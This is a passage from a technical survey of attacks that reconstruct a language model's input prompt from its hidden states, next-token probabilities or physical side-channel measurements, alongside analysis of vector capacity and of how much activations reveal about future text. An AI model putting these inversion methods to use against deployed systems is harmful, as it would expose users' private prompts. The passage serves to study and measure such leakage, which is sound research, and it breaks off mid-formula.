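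Each layer computes its states entirely from those of the layer before. An attacker with the layer-16 states could therefore run layers 17 to 24 and attack the result, so anything recoverable from the layer-24 states must also be recoverable from the layer-16 states. Yet token F1 was 75.3 at layer 24 and 69.1 at layer 16, so the attack at layer 16 must have missed information that was there. Dong and colleagues also suspect that the optimisation was the problem. It stopped improving after 20,000 steps at layer 16 but continued to improve until step 30,000 at layer 24.

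The same reasoning applies to layer 32. An attacker with the layer-32 states can calculate the model's next-token probabilities from the last one. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, an older attack called logit2text used only next-token probabilities and recovered 25.4% of the prompts exactly, while Token Basis Selection recovered 4.0% from all the layer-32 states. Logit2text had the advantage of training on similar instructions, whereas Token Basis Selection requires no training data. Still, the layer-32 states clearly contained much more of the wording than Token Basis Selection recovered.

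The size of the optimisation steps can also affect how much of the prompt an attack recovers. On long coding prompts, Token Basis Selection scored a token F1 of 49.6 from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, and 76.2 with steps a fifth as large.

In a July 2026 study of GPT-2 Small, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly from the last layer. Their attack tests real tokens only after it has finished adjusting the vector. A more thorough version recovered 97.5%. They attribute the gain to testing up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000, but they also doubled the gradient steps from 1,000 to 2,000. With 2,000 steps and the narrower search, the attack recovered about 84% of prompts, so both changes seem to have helped.

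Słowikowski and Majewski then ran three attacks on the same 100 prompts. The basic version of their own attack recovered 73% of them exactly, the thorough version 96%, and SIPIT 100%. SIPIT was also at least 27 times faster. All three attacks used the same model and layer, so the basic version must have missed the other 27% because its search was weaker.

Most errors were on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their starting vectors lie close together, so a slightly inaccurate vector ends up nearest to the wrong token's. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover because their vectors are farther from others. Vec2text, by contrast, was least accurate on specialised terms.

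An attacker can also detect these errors without knowing the original text. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the model on a correct reconstruction, the resulting hidden states were almost identical to the leaked ones. A single wrong token created a clear mismatch at its position and later ones. By the end of the prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct reconstruction. An attacker could use this mismatch as a signal to go back and search more widely.

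Deeper layers may still lose some information. Von Strauss found a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers, after rounding the hidden states themselves to 4 bits, but none at 8 bits. The most direct test would be to run SIPIT on Dong and colleagues' 479 prompts at every layer in the table, but neither team did this. The available evidence suggests that a low recovery rate at a deep layer mainly reflects a weak attack.

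### The effect of model size

Larger models don't appear to be safer from inversion. On counselling prompts, Token Basis Selection scored a token F1 of 88.3 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, compared with 78.5 on Llama 3 8B with the same settings. However, better settings raised the 8B score to 95.0, and the 70B score has a standard error of about five points. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's wider states, with 8,192 numbers instead of 4,096, retain more of the text, but the two models also differ in depth and training.

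The black-box inverter gives similar results at both sizes. On long counselling prompts, it reached a token F1 of 90.8 for the 70B model and 88.8 for Llama 3 8B. It recovered 2% of the prompts exactly from the 70B model. The main obstacle for an attacker is the time and memory required. Token Basis Selection took seven times as long on the 70B model and used ten times as much memory.

Differences between model families can be larger than any effect of size seen so far. Token Basis Selection recovered none of the long coding prompts exactly from Llama 3 8B. It recovered 64% of the long prompts in one coding collection when applied to the middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which is similar in size. On the same collection, it recovered 12.9% from the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B. Dong and colleagues suspect the cause is a small difference in how Qwen computes attention, but they haven't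 tested this by training a model with and without it.

SIPIT's recovery time may depend more on vocabulary size than on model size. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar numbers of parameters, but Llama's vocabulary is four times as large and its prompts took about five times as long to recover. SIPIT recovered every prompt from both models, so these tests can't show whether its accuracy changes with scale. Słowikowski and Majewski studied only GPT-2 Small and leave open how model size affects their own attack. In a larger model, starting vectors could be further apart, which would help the attacker, or closer together, which would make errors more likely.

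To isolate the effect of model size, researchers would need to attack several models from one family at the same relative depth, after tuning the attack for each. None of these studies did this for attacks that use the hidden states at every position.

### One state per token or one state for the whole prompt

The recovery of a 4,112-token prompt may give the impression that a hidden state can hold thousands of tokens. But the attacker had 4,112 states, one for each token. Given the tokens before it, each state only has to single out one more. In a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes

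log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits.

The whole prompt comes to at most about 70,000 bits, and each vector has to supply only 17 of them.

An attack that uses the hidden states at every position can recover a prompt even if no single state contains much of it. In a model without attention, for example, each state would depend only on the token at its own position. An attacker could recover a prompt of any length by looking up each state in a table, but could learn only the last token from the last state. Real models move information between positions, but the residual stream can also carry each token's starting vector forward, so an attack that uses every position can still succeed.

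The injectivity theorem is stronger than what SIPIT demonstrates in practice, because the theorem applies to the last state alone, while SIPIT also needs the earlier states. Attacks that start from a single state use trained decoders and recover much less.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much text such a decoder can recover. As in the first pass of vec2text, a small trained network turns the state into several vectors, which a language model reads in place of tokens to write out the text. Most of their tests used 640,000 Wikipedia passages for training and 1,000 others for evaluation.

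With 16-token passages, the decoder recovered roughly half the words. ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap from 0 to 1, much like token F1, was 0.46 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.64 for Gemma 7B at each model's best layer. The two Llama models scored nearly the same despite their difference in size, while scores for the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.48 to 0.64.

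Longer passages were harder to recover. For Llama 3.1 8B at layer 10, ROUGE-1 fell from about 0.60 with 8 tokens to 0.36 with 64. For Llama 3.2 3B, ROUGE-1 was 0.30 with both 128 and 256 tokens. The reconstructions preserved the general topic better than the wording. Some of the remaining word overlap probably comes from common words that appear in almost any English text of that length.

Some reconstructions were very good, while others got important details wrong. From one state of Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder reproduced a short introduction to the actor Phil LaMarr with a token F1 of 94. From a state of Mistral-7B, it correctly described a list of foreign-language films submitted to the Academy Awards but changed the 37th awards to the 80th and 18 films to 14. Zhao and colleagues also trained a control decoder on states paired with unrelated texts. The control performed far worse, so the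 real decoder wasn't relying only on its knowledge of ordinary English.

The last position's state can contain more about the rest of the prompt at layer 10 than at layer 5, because attention brings in information from other positions between those layers. Recovery from a single state was best around layers 10 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 26 in Gemma 7B. A future-text experiment that uses only one layer could therefore miss information that a decoder would find at another.

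Zhao and colleagues also retrained vec2text for last-token states, using passages of up to 32 tokens. Its corrections had produced most of the exact matches on sentence embeddings, but they did not help here. After 50 rounds of correction, token F1 was still 31 for Mistral-7B and had fallen from 29 to 27 for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference between two last-token states may contain less information about how to improve a guess than the difference between two sentence embeddings.

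*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that estimates a model's hidden state from physical measurements of the device running it. A version of T5 trained on 2.68 million examples then reconstructs the prompt from a single estimated state of Llama 3.2 1B, a vector of 2,048 numbers. It aims to recover the prompt's meaning rather than its exact wording.

Attackers can also obtain a final-layer state from the model's next-token probabilities. A model calculates these by multiplying the state at the last position by a fixed matrix and rescaling the results. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reverse this calculation. If the state has 4,096 numbers, the probabilities of slightly more than 4,096 tokens are normally enough to reconstruct it, up to a fixed linear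 transformation. The paper's attack, PILS, reconstructs the state at each step as the model writes its answer, and a trained T5 model turns the sequence of states into the prompt.

With only the first step, which amounts to a single state, PILS recovered 24.3% of instructions to Llama 2 Chat exactly, with a token F1 of 72.9. The instructions came from the same collection as Dong and colleagues' short prompts. With 64 steps, the exact-match rate rose to 51.1% and F1 to 88.9. On coding prompts from a collection it had not trained on, exact match rose from 3.2% to 60.5%. The probabilities matter a great deal. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured an average exact-match rate of 4% across eight collections of user prompts for an attack that sees only the text of the answer.

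Extra steps help partly because models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt in their answers. In one case, PILS recovered the word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear". But in principle, the later states add no information about the prompt. Nazir and colleagues had the model choose the most probable token at every step, so the prompt determined every later state. If the first state identifies the prompt, as the theorem implies, then it also determines those later states. The extra steps more than doubled the exact-match rate by making the same information easier for the decoder to read.

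## How much text a single vector can hold

Attacks on a single hidden state usually recover only part of the prompt, possibly because the vector is too small to hold the rest. Whether it is too small depends on its capacity, the largest amount of text that any vector of its size could store.

GTR-base, the encoder that vec2text inverted most successfully, produces a vector of 768 numbers. At 32 bits each, that is 24,576 bits, according to The Gradient. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes log₂(32,000) ≈ 15 bits, so 32 random tokens need only about 480 bits, or about 2% of the vector's bits.

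Ordinary text needs fewer bits because much of it is predictable. A compression program that uses a language model's predictions can store the next token in one bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, or in about ten bits if the probability is 1/1,000. In general, a token with probability p needs −log₂ p bits, and *Information Capacity* (2025) describes coding methods that compress a whole text to nearly the sum of these amounts.

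*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bits per token it takes to encode excerpts from books using the predictions of SmolLM2, a small open model. The average was 4.09 over the first 128 tokens and 3.62 over the first 1,024, because a longer excerpt gives the model more context to predict from. At a rounded 3.5 bits per token, a 32-token passage takes 112 bits.

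### From a recovery rate to a number of bits

A successful attack puts a lower limit on how much information a vector stores about the text, while the vector's capacity sets the upper limit. Because the attack computes its reconstruction from the vector, the reconstruction can't contain more information about the text than the vector does. Fano's inequality converts the attack's error rate into this lower limit, measured in bits.

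Suppose the text is one of *M* equally likely passages, so that knowing English gives the attacker no head start, and the attack gets it wrong with probability *e*. Someone who sees the attack's answer may still need two more facts to know the true passage. Whether the answer is right costs at most H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits. If the answer is wrong, identifying the right passage among the others costs at most log₂(M − 1) bits, but this happens only a fraction *e* of the time. Subtracting both costs from the original uncertainty, log₂ M, gives the least that the vector can contain:

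I(X; h) ≥ log₂ M − H(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, so *e* is 0.08. If there are 2¹¹² equally likely passages, the bound is

112 − 0.40 − 8.96 ≈ 103 bits.

The passages contain only 112 bits, or 0.4% of the vector's capacity, so even a perfect attack couldn't have shown that the vector holds more. This figure is an illustration and not a measurement, because real passages aren't equally likely.

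Longer passages contain more information, but the exact-match rate is a poor measure of how much of it an attack recovers. Vec2text exactly recovered 8.0% of 81-token texts from an OpenAI encoder. On the same assumptions, each text has about 284 bits, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only 22 bits on the information in its vector. The bound uses only the exact-match rate here, so it treats a reconstruction with one wrong token the same as gibberish. The token F1 of 84 in that test suggests that the vectors contained far more than 22 bits.

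### When two prompts must share a state

Capacity seems to conflict with the injectivity theorem, under which two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits and can therefore take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are 128,000ⁿ prompts of *n* tokens. The prompts outnumber the states once

n > 65,536 / log₂(128,000) ≈ 3,860.

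Beyond that length, some prompts must collide.

The theorem still holds because it is about real numbers, which have unlimited digits. Any finite number of prompts can each have a different real-valued state, even if those states are very close together. A computer rounds those values, so two states that differ only in the dropped digits become identical. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that rounding can create such collisions. Their theorem guarantees that the distance between two states is almost surely above zero, but not that it is large enough to remain after rounding.

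For some prompts it becomes too small well before 3,860 tokens. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two final states get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, assuming the model's information about position fades with distance. They also measured this effect in Gemma 7B.

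In a related test, they gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. It began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. Von Strauss likewise found that the pairs of prompts that are hardest to separate get closer together in longer contexts, relative to the number of tokens on which they differ.

Ordinary texts could stay distinct at much greater lengths, because nearly all of the 128,000ⁿ possible prompts of *n* tokens are gibberish. At 3.62 bits per token, there are roughly 2^(3.62n) plausible texts, which outnumber the vector's possible states only when *n* exceeds about 18,100. Even then, the argument implies only that at least two of these texts share a state. There are more of them than anyone could ever write, so an attacker has little reason to expect two real documents to collide.

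### Cramming text into a vector

These limits assume a perfect code, which a language model may not be able to read. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* tests how much text real models can recover from one vector. The researchers placed a random vector at the start of the model's input, followed by the text they wanted to store. They froze the model's weights and used up to 5,000 gradient steps to adjust the vector so that the model would predict each token from the vector and the tokens before it. Every text needs its own vector, and finding one can take 10 to 20 minutes on a large model.

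The table gives the longest texts for which the models predicted at least 99% of tokens correctly. It also gives the average information gain, which is how many fewer bits it takes to encode a text when the model has the vector. Pythia is an older family of open models.

| Model | Book excerpts (tokens) | Random words (tokens) | Gain on books (bits) | Gain on random words (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
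| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct twice as many tokens of books as of random words, but the gain in bits was nearly the same. The model can predict much of a book by itself, and the vector supplies the rest. The model reconstructed a text perfectly if the text required fewer bits than the model's limit. Above the limit, the model made errors, and the vector reduced the number of bits required by a roughly constant amount. The maximum was the same, 1,568 tokens, for fan fiction published after October 2024, which the models couldn't have seen in training.

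The gain of 4,866 bits is about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector. The usable share of the capacity depends on the model as well as the vector's size. Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3.2 1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but Llama stored three times as many tokens. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. With one layer, the model could reproduce 97 tokens from a vector, and with four layers it could reproduce 400, compared with 1,438 for the full model. Cramming therefore measures how much text one decoder can recover from a vector, and a better decoder might recover more.

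The 99% threshold is also more lenient than it looks, because the model always had the correct earlier tokens when it predicted the next one. When Tarasov and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write out the 1,568-token texts unaided, it got 40% of tokens right on average, and about 1% in another set of runs. The few errors that the threshold allowed tended to fall on the first or second token, and after a wrong start the unaided model wrote something else entirely.

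Their own method avoids this by storing one token, then two, and so on, adjusting the vector each time until the model reproduces the whole text without error. It reached an average of 1,438 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, and 1,064 in another set of runs. The original figure of 1,568 was therefore somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude.

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, also required the model to write the exact text by itself. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 of their main test texts, 20 of which averaged 237 tokens. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced only 4 of the 40 longer texts.

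A model that writes one token at a time gets help from the tokens it has already written. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed this help by having the model produce every token in a single pass. They gave it two trained vectors, one in the first position and copies of the other in the rest. Llama 3.1 8B produced up to 724 tokens this way with at least 99% accuracy. Two vectors seem necessary, since Llama 3.2 1B got only 45% of tokens right on two-token texts when given copies of just one.

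Mezentsev and Oseledets also trained vectors for several continuations of the same passage. These vectors were closer together than vectors for equally similar continuations of different passages. A vector that stores a continuation may therefore also reflect the text that came before it.

### Stored text and text the model has read

Each of these experiments starts with a known text and takes hundreds or thousands of steps to find a vector that makes the model reproduce it. The hidden states in an inversion attack come from a model that processed the text once. Crammed vectors differ from these states in several ways, so cramming is a poor guide to what ordinary activations contain.

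Many different crammed vectors can store the same text, and some of them are nearly perpendicular to each other. Crammed vectors also interfere with the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues put a crammed vector in front of the same text that it stored and had Llama 3.1 8B choose the most likely of four endings. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41% (guessing would give 25%). On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model stopped giving valid answers, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. Sastre and Rosá couldn't get their models to use the stored text for anything except reciting it.

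Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, tried to make one of the two vectors in the single-pass method resemble an ordinary sentence embedding of the same text. Pushing the vector weakly towards the embedding left the similarity close to zero, and pushing it strongly badly damaged the reconstruction. But they could meet a looser requirement, making the similarities between different texts' vectors follow those between the texts' sentence embeddings, without losing reconstruction accuracy.

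*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) measured how much text a decoder can recover after a model reads it in the ordinary way. Badger froze several models and trained a decoder to rebuild the input from the last token's final-layer state. The decoder had to put each token in the right position, a stricter test than token F1.

With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the decoder recovered 35% of tokens in 16-token texts, 11% in 64-token texts and 5.3% in 512-token texts. Results were similar for BERT large and Qwen 3 0.6B. With untrained networks, it recovered 4.7% of tokens in 512-token texts, so at that length it was getting very little from what the models had learned.

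Badger then trained autoencoders, which learn to compress a text into one vector and restore it. SONAR, which some future-text decoders use, is also an autoencoder. On 256-token texts, a transformer autoencoder restored 95.4% of tokens and another design, the masked mixer, restored 99.6%. These models read each text only once, so a single pass can store hundreds of tokens in one vector if the model is trained to do so. Ordinary language models are trained to predict the next token, which usually depends on only a few earlier ones. Badger argues that this training therefore does little to make them keep a full record of the text in one vector.

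The low scores could also mean that the decoders were too weak, since the injectivity theorem implies that the last state identifies the whole prompt. Badger checked this by freezing trained autoencoders and training new decoders for them. On 512-token texts, a new decoder recovered 77% of tokens from the masked mixer's vectors, compared with 92% for the original. Training a new decoder misses some information, but if ordinary states were equally easy to decode, the loss would be far too small to explain a score of 5%. Ordinary states may be harder to decode, because an autoencoder trains its vectors and decoder to work together.

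### Room for a future paragraph

At 4 bits per token, a 100-token paragraph takes 400 bits, which is 0.6% of the 65,536 bits in a hidden state of Llama 3 8B and 8% of what cramming stored in a vector of the same size. A summary of the paragraph would need fewer bits.

The text a model has already read doesn't seem to reduce how much a vector can hold. Tarasov and colleagues gave SmolLM2 up to 1,024 tokens of a book and used a crammed vector to store only what came next. The vector held about 360 tokens of the continuation, compared with 335 when the model had no earlier text. A single activation is therefore large enough to store an upcoming paragraph.

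However, the researchers could make that vector only because they had the continuation. A model still processing the prompt has to predict what might come next, and the vector's capacity doesn't show whether the model predicts more than a token or two ahead.

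## Whether inversion rates bound the information about future text

An activation that identifies the whole prompt must also contain all the information the prompt provides about the text that follows. This argument from inversion is stronger than the argument from capacity.

### From the prompt to the continuation

The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Between a prompt *X* and its continuation *Y*, it is

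I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to encode a continuation when the prompt is unknown, and H(Y|X) is the average when the prompt is known. Both assume the best possible code, and both depend on which prompts the experimenter uses.

1. The model computes the activation *h* from *X* alone. For someone who already knows *X*, *h* therefore adds nothing about *Y*.
2. Processing data can't increase its mutual information with anything else, a rule called the data processing inequality. So I(h;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).
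3. If the map from *X* to *h* is injective, one can in principle compute *X* from *h*. The same rule then applies in reverse, and I(X;Y) ≤ I(h;Y).
4. The two quantities are therefore equal. The activation holds exactly as much information about the continuation as the prompt does.

None of these steps depends on whether the model has planned anything. The result also holds if *Y* is the text that a human author wrote next, because *h* still depends only on *X*. Someone who has the prompt and unlimited computing time learns nothing more about the continuation from the activation, which can at most save them computation.

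### The part that sampling decides

The ceiling I(X;Y) leaves out H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains after reading the prompt. When a model generates text, this uncertainty comes from the random draw of each token. The sampling program gets its random numbers from outside the model, so an activation computed before a draw contains no information about the random number that draw will use.

Suppose a prompt asks for a paragraph about either volcanoes or whales, and the model gives each topic a probability of 50%. Before the model samples the token that settles the topic, no decoder can predict the topic correctly more than half the time on average. If the experimenter saves *h* after the model has processed that token, a decoder can be right every time.

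The earlier activation is still informative. Suppose there are four such prompts, all equally common, which offer eight different topics between them. Without the activation, a decoder guesses the topic correctly one time in eight. With it, the decoder can work out which prompt the model read and so guess correctly half the time. The activation removes 2 of the topic's 3 bits of uncertainty, and the draw resolves the last one.

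A less even choice raises the limit. If the model favours volcanoes by 80% to 20%, a decoder that always answers "volcanoes" is right 80% of the time. If a single token settles the topic, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, and the limit rises to 94%. If the program always picks the most probable token, H(Y|X) is zero and the activation determines the entire continuation, even if it runs to thousands of tokens. The vector *h* is the same in all these cases, so how much future text it contains depends partly on a setting that takes effect only after the model has computed *h*.

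Exact wording is much harder to predict than the topic. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, found that the average uncertainty in models' predictions on long documents was close to the number of bits needed to encode the tokens that actually came next. A model that samples at a temperature of 1 should therefore introduce about 4 bits of randomness per token, roughly what it takes to encode each token of a book. On that estimate, most of the 400 bits in a 100-token paragraph don't exist until the model samples the tokens. No decoder can be expected to reproduce the paragraph exactly, so experimenters can use the similarity between two continuations of the same prompt as a practical ceiling on a decoder's performance.

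### Information without a readable plan

Pochinkov and colleagues proposed defining a plan as whatever someone can decode from a model's activations about text it has not yet written. Under this definition, almost any model has a plan unless the definition also limits what the decoder may do.

A decoder could recover the prompt from the activation, then run the model on that prompt many times and record how often each continuation occurs. SIPIT can recover the prompt if it has the states at every position. With only the last state, a search through every possible prompt would work in principle. With enough runs, no decoder can predict better, because this one learns the same probabilities from which the real continuation is sampled. Yet it computes the continuations only after the experimenter has saved the activation, so it would do just as well on a model that computed nothing in advance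 beyond its next token. A weaker version can arise by accident, since a decoder that recovers only the topic of the prompt can often guess the topic of the continuation.

The theorem that Nikolaou and colleagues proved also covers untrained networks. If an untrained copy of Llama processes the first half of a news article, its last state contains exactly as much information about the second half as the trained model's state does, although the untrained copy would continue the article with gibberish. Training changes how easily a decoder can extract that information.

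An encrypted message may contain a plan that nobody can read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes someone who intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them.

Their more precise version uses RSA, a standard encryption scheme. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power could convert the plain text to the encrypted text and back, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as whether the message is a threat. But a program built to process language can predict the label from the plain text and gets practically no information about it from the encrypted text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives pseudorandom number generators as another example. Their output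 follows from a fixed calculation but is unpredictable to an observer with limited computing time.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues propose measuring only the information that a specified set of decoders can extract. They call this set a predictive family, written V. Each decoder *f* in V takes either the activation *h* or an empty input ∅ and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The usable information is

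I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|h).

H_V(Y|h) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[h](y) that the decoders in V can reach, where *y* is the actual continuation. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest average they can reach with the empty input. Usable information is H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|h), the average number of bits that the activation saves. It is never negative, because V must include the option of ignoring the input. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

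An example shows how a layer can raise usable information. Suppose two numbers in an activation, *a* and *b*, are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model will write about volcanoes if they match and about whales if they differ, so the activation contains 1 bit about the topic. Let V contain only linear decoders, which turn a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability. No weighted sum separates the matching pairs from the differing ones, so the best linear decoder always gives each topic a probability of 50%, and the usable information is zero.

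Now suppose the next layer multiplies the two numbers and adds the product to the residual stream. The product is 1 for volcanoes and −1 for whales, so a linear decoder can now be almost certain of the topic. The usable information rises to almost 1 bit, although the total information was already 1 bit before the multiplication.

Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that this doesn't violate the inequality, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use. Both use the same formula, so they differ only in wording.

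The total information about future text across all positions can't increase from one layer to the next, though attention can add information to a single position. But if the theorem applies at the first layer, the last position's state there already identifies the whole prompt. So if a decoder predicts later text better from layer 20 than from layer 5, the layers in between probably made the information easier to extract.

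The choice of decoders matters as much as the choice of layer. A small neural network that can multiply would recover the full bit from the earlier activation, and the decoder that recovers the prompt and runs the model would recover everything at every layer. Measuring what the model has already worked out requires decoders too simple to compute it themselves. If the concern is an eavesdropper, the measurement should allow the strongest decoder the eavesdropper could run.

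*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information, unlike mutual information, can differ between the two directions. It also describes a conditional version, which measures how much *h* helps a decoder that already has another variable. When that variable is the prompt, the conditional mutual information is always zero, but the conditional usable information can be positive if the model has done some computation about future text that the permitted decoders can't do from the prompt alone. Jung and colleagues came close to measuring this when they compared their decoders with predictors that had only the story so far.

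### What a predictor has to keep

An ideal predictor needs only the information in the prompt that helps predict the text that follows. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies sources of text simple enough that we can calculate exactly what that information is.

One source repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. A reader who starts at an unknown point has a belief state, which is the probability of being at each of the three points in the pattern. Each probability starts at one third. If the first token is a 1, it could be the fixed 1 or a random bit equal to 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. If the second token is also a 1, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random bit, so the reader knows the position from then on.

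A 300-token prompt from this source contains 100 random bits, none of which affects later tokens. To predict the future as well as possible, a model needs only its position in the pattern, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. An activation that held only this position would therefore contain all the information the prompt gives about future text. From that activation, an attacker could reconstruct all the fixed tokens and guess about half of the random ones correctly, getting about 83% of tokens right but almost never the whole prompt.

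The injectivity theorem implies that a real transformer's last state would also distinguish prompts that differ only in their old random bits. An inversion attack that recovered those bits would measure information that is irrelevant to later text.

A belief state can contain information about later tokens that a predictor would lose if it kept only its next-token probabilities. If the reader sees a 1 and then a 0, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just as it was at the start, but the token after that is a 1 with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2.

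Shai and colleagues found that small trained transformers do keep such distinctions. One of their sources produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. They fitted a linear map from a transformer's activations to the belief states. Distances between the decoded states closely followed distances between the true states (R² = 0.95), but followed differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The map worked only when it used the activations of all layers together.

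These sources have three to five hidden states and at most three different tokens. Shai and colleagues expect the belief states for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could store them only in compressed form. They didn't test whether the transformers use the belief states to make predictions.

Researchers can estimate how much information earlier English text contains about later text, although no one can calculate the belief states of English. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) had the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 predict the second half of excerpts from old books and Wikipedia, with and without the first half. The benefit of having the first half grew as a power of the excerpt's length. Lufkin and colleagues put the exponents at about 0.57 to 0.76. A text 16 times longer contains roughly 16 times as much information, but on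 these figures its two halves share only five to eight times as much. The fraction of a prompt's information that helps predict later text therefore shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

However, *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that, for many kinds of text, predictions keep improving as the context grows to at least about 10,000 characters.

Estimates like these can overstate how much the first half helps if the model is especially bad at predicting the second half by itself, or understate it if the model makes poor use of a long context. Lufkin and colleagues warn that the measured benefit is not guaranteed to equal or bound the mutual information. Similarly, a future-text decoder's improvement over a weak baseline can exceed the true I(X;Y). The average number of bits a decoder needs to encode the continuation is safer to interpret, because it can't fall below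 H(Y|X).

Chen and colleagues also prove that a model can capture the dependence between past and future text only if its stored state is large enough. In a transformer, that state consists of the vectors that attention saves for every earlier token, so it grows with the prompt. The last activation is not a bottleneck, because the model can leave a later detail unresolved and go back to the prompt when it needs it. Shai and colleagues suggest that the layers at each position should together hold everything needed to predict all the future text. This is still a hypothesis for transformers, but an earlier theorem establishes something similar for recurrent networks, which have to carry everything forward in one state.

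Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, heavily compressed activations to see what information would remain. They trained small transformers to find a route through a graph, given a list of its edges. Every graph had two correct routes and one decoy that ended in the wrong place. A separate network reduced the activations for the whole list to one of 256 codes, or at most 8 bits.

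On short routes, the codes had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the correct route the model didn't take as with the decoy. A complete record of the prompt would include the decoy's edges too, so the compression seems to have preferentially kept information relevant to the answer. On longer routes, for which the team calculated the figure differently, the ratio was only 1.45.

The same method gave a short horizon for an artificial grammar. The codes contained about a fifth as much information about the model's state ten tokens into its output as about its state at the start. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use these figures only for comparison and don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

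### Rounding, single states and failed probes

Because rounding can make two prompts share a state, I(h;Y) may fall below I(X;Y) in practice. But rounding can't destroy more information about the future than it destroys about the prompt:

I(X;Y) − I(h;Y) ≤ H(X|h).

H(X|h) is the uncertainty about the prompt that remains given the activation. If the activation leaves two equally likely prompts, the loss of information about future text is at most 1 bit, and it is zero if both prompts give every continuation the same probability. If two prompts have the same final-layer state, their next-token probabilities are the same, because the model computes them from that state. The probabilities of later tokens can still differ, because attention also uses the states at earlier positions.

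When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, the distance between the closest pair of final-layer states rose from 1.274 to 2.281. Rounding the weights changes the model but not the precision of the saved states, so this test is less relevant here than von Strauss's, which rounded the states themselves.

A more practical objection is that future-text experiments usually read a single position. The equality still holds for the last position, but the high recovery rates of attacks that use every position don't apply to it. The most that a state could contain about future text is also lower at earlier positions, because the model computes those states without the rest of the prompt. If the last sentence of a prompt changes the subject, a state from before that sentence can't reflect the change.

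Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe (a small decoder trained to read some property from activations) or an inversion method fails, missing information is never the reason. This follows from their theorem for properties of the prompt, given exact numbers, but not for properties of future text. A probe may fail to predict whether the next paragraph will be about volcanoes or whales because the program hasn't yet drawn the token that determines the topic.

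Even when the information is present, a probe's failure can be evidence that the model hasn't yet processed it. In the example with *a* and *b*, a linear probe fails at the earlier layer because the model hasn't yet compared the two numbers. But such a failure can't prove that the processing hasn't happened. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that makes perfect predictions for the source with 36 belief states without representing those states linearly.

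### What a recovery rate does bound

A high recovery rate gives a lower bound on the total information about future text. Rearranging the inequality above gives

I(h;Y) ≥ I(X;Y) − H(X|h),

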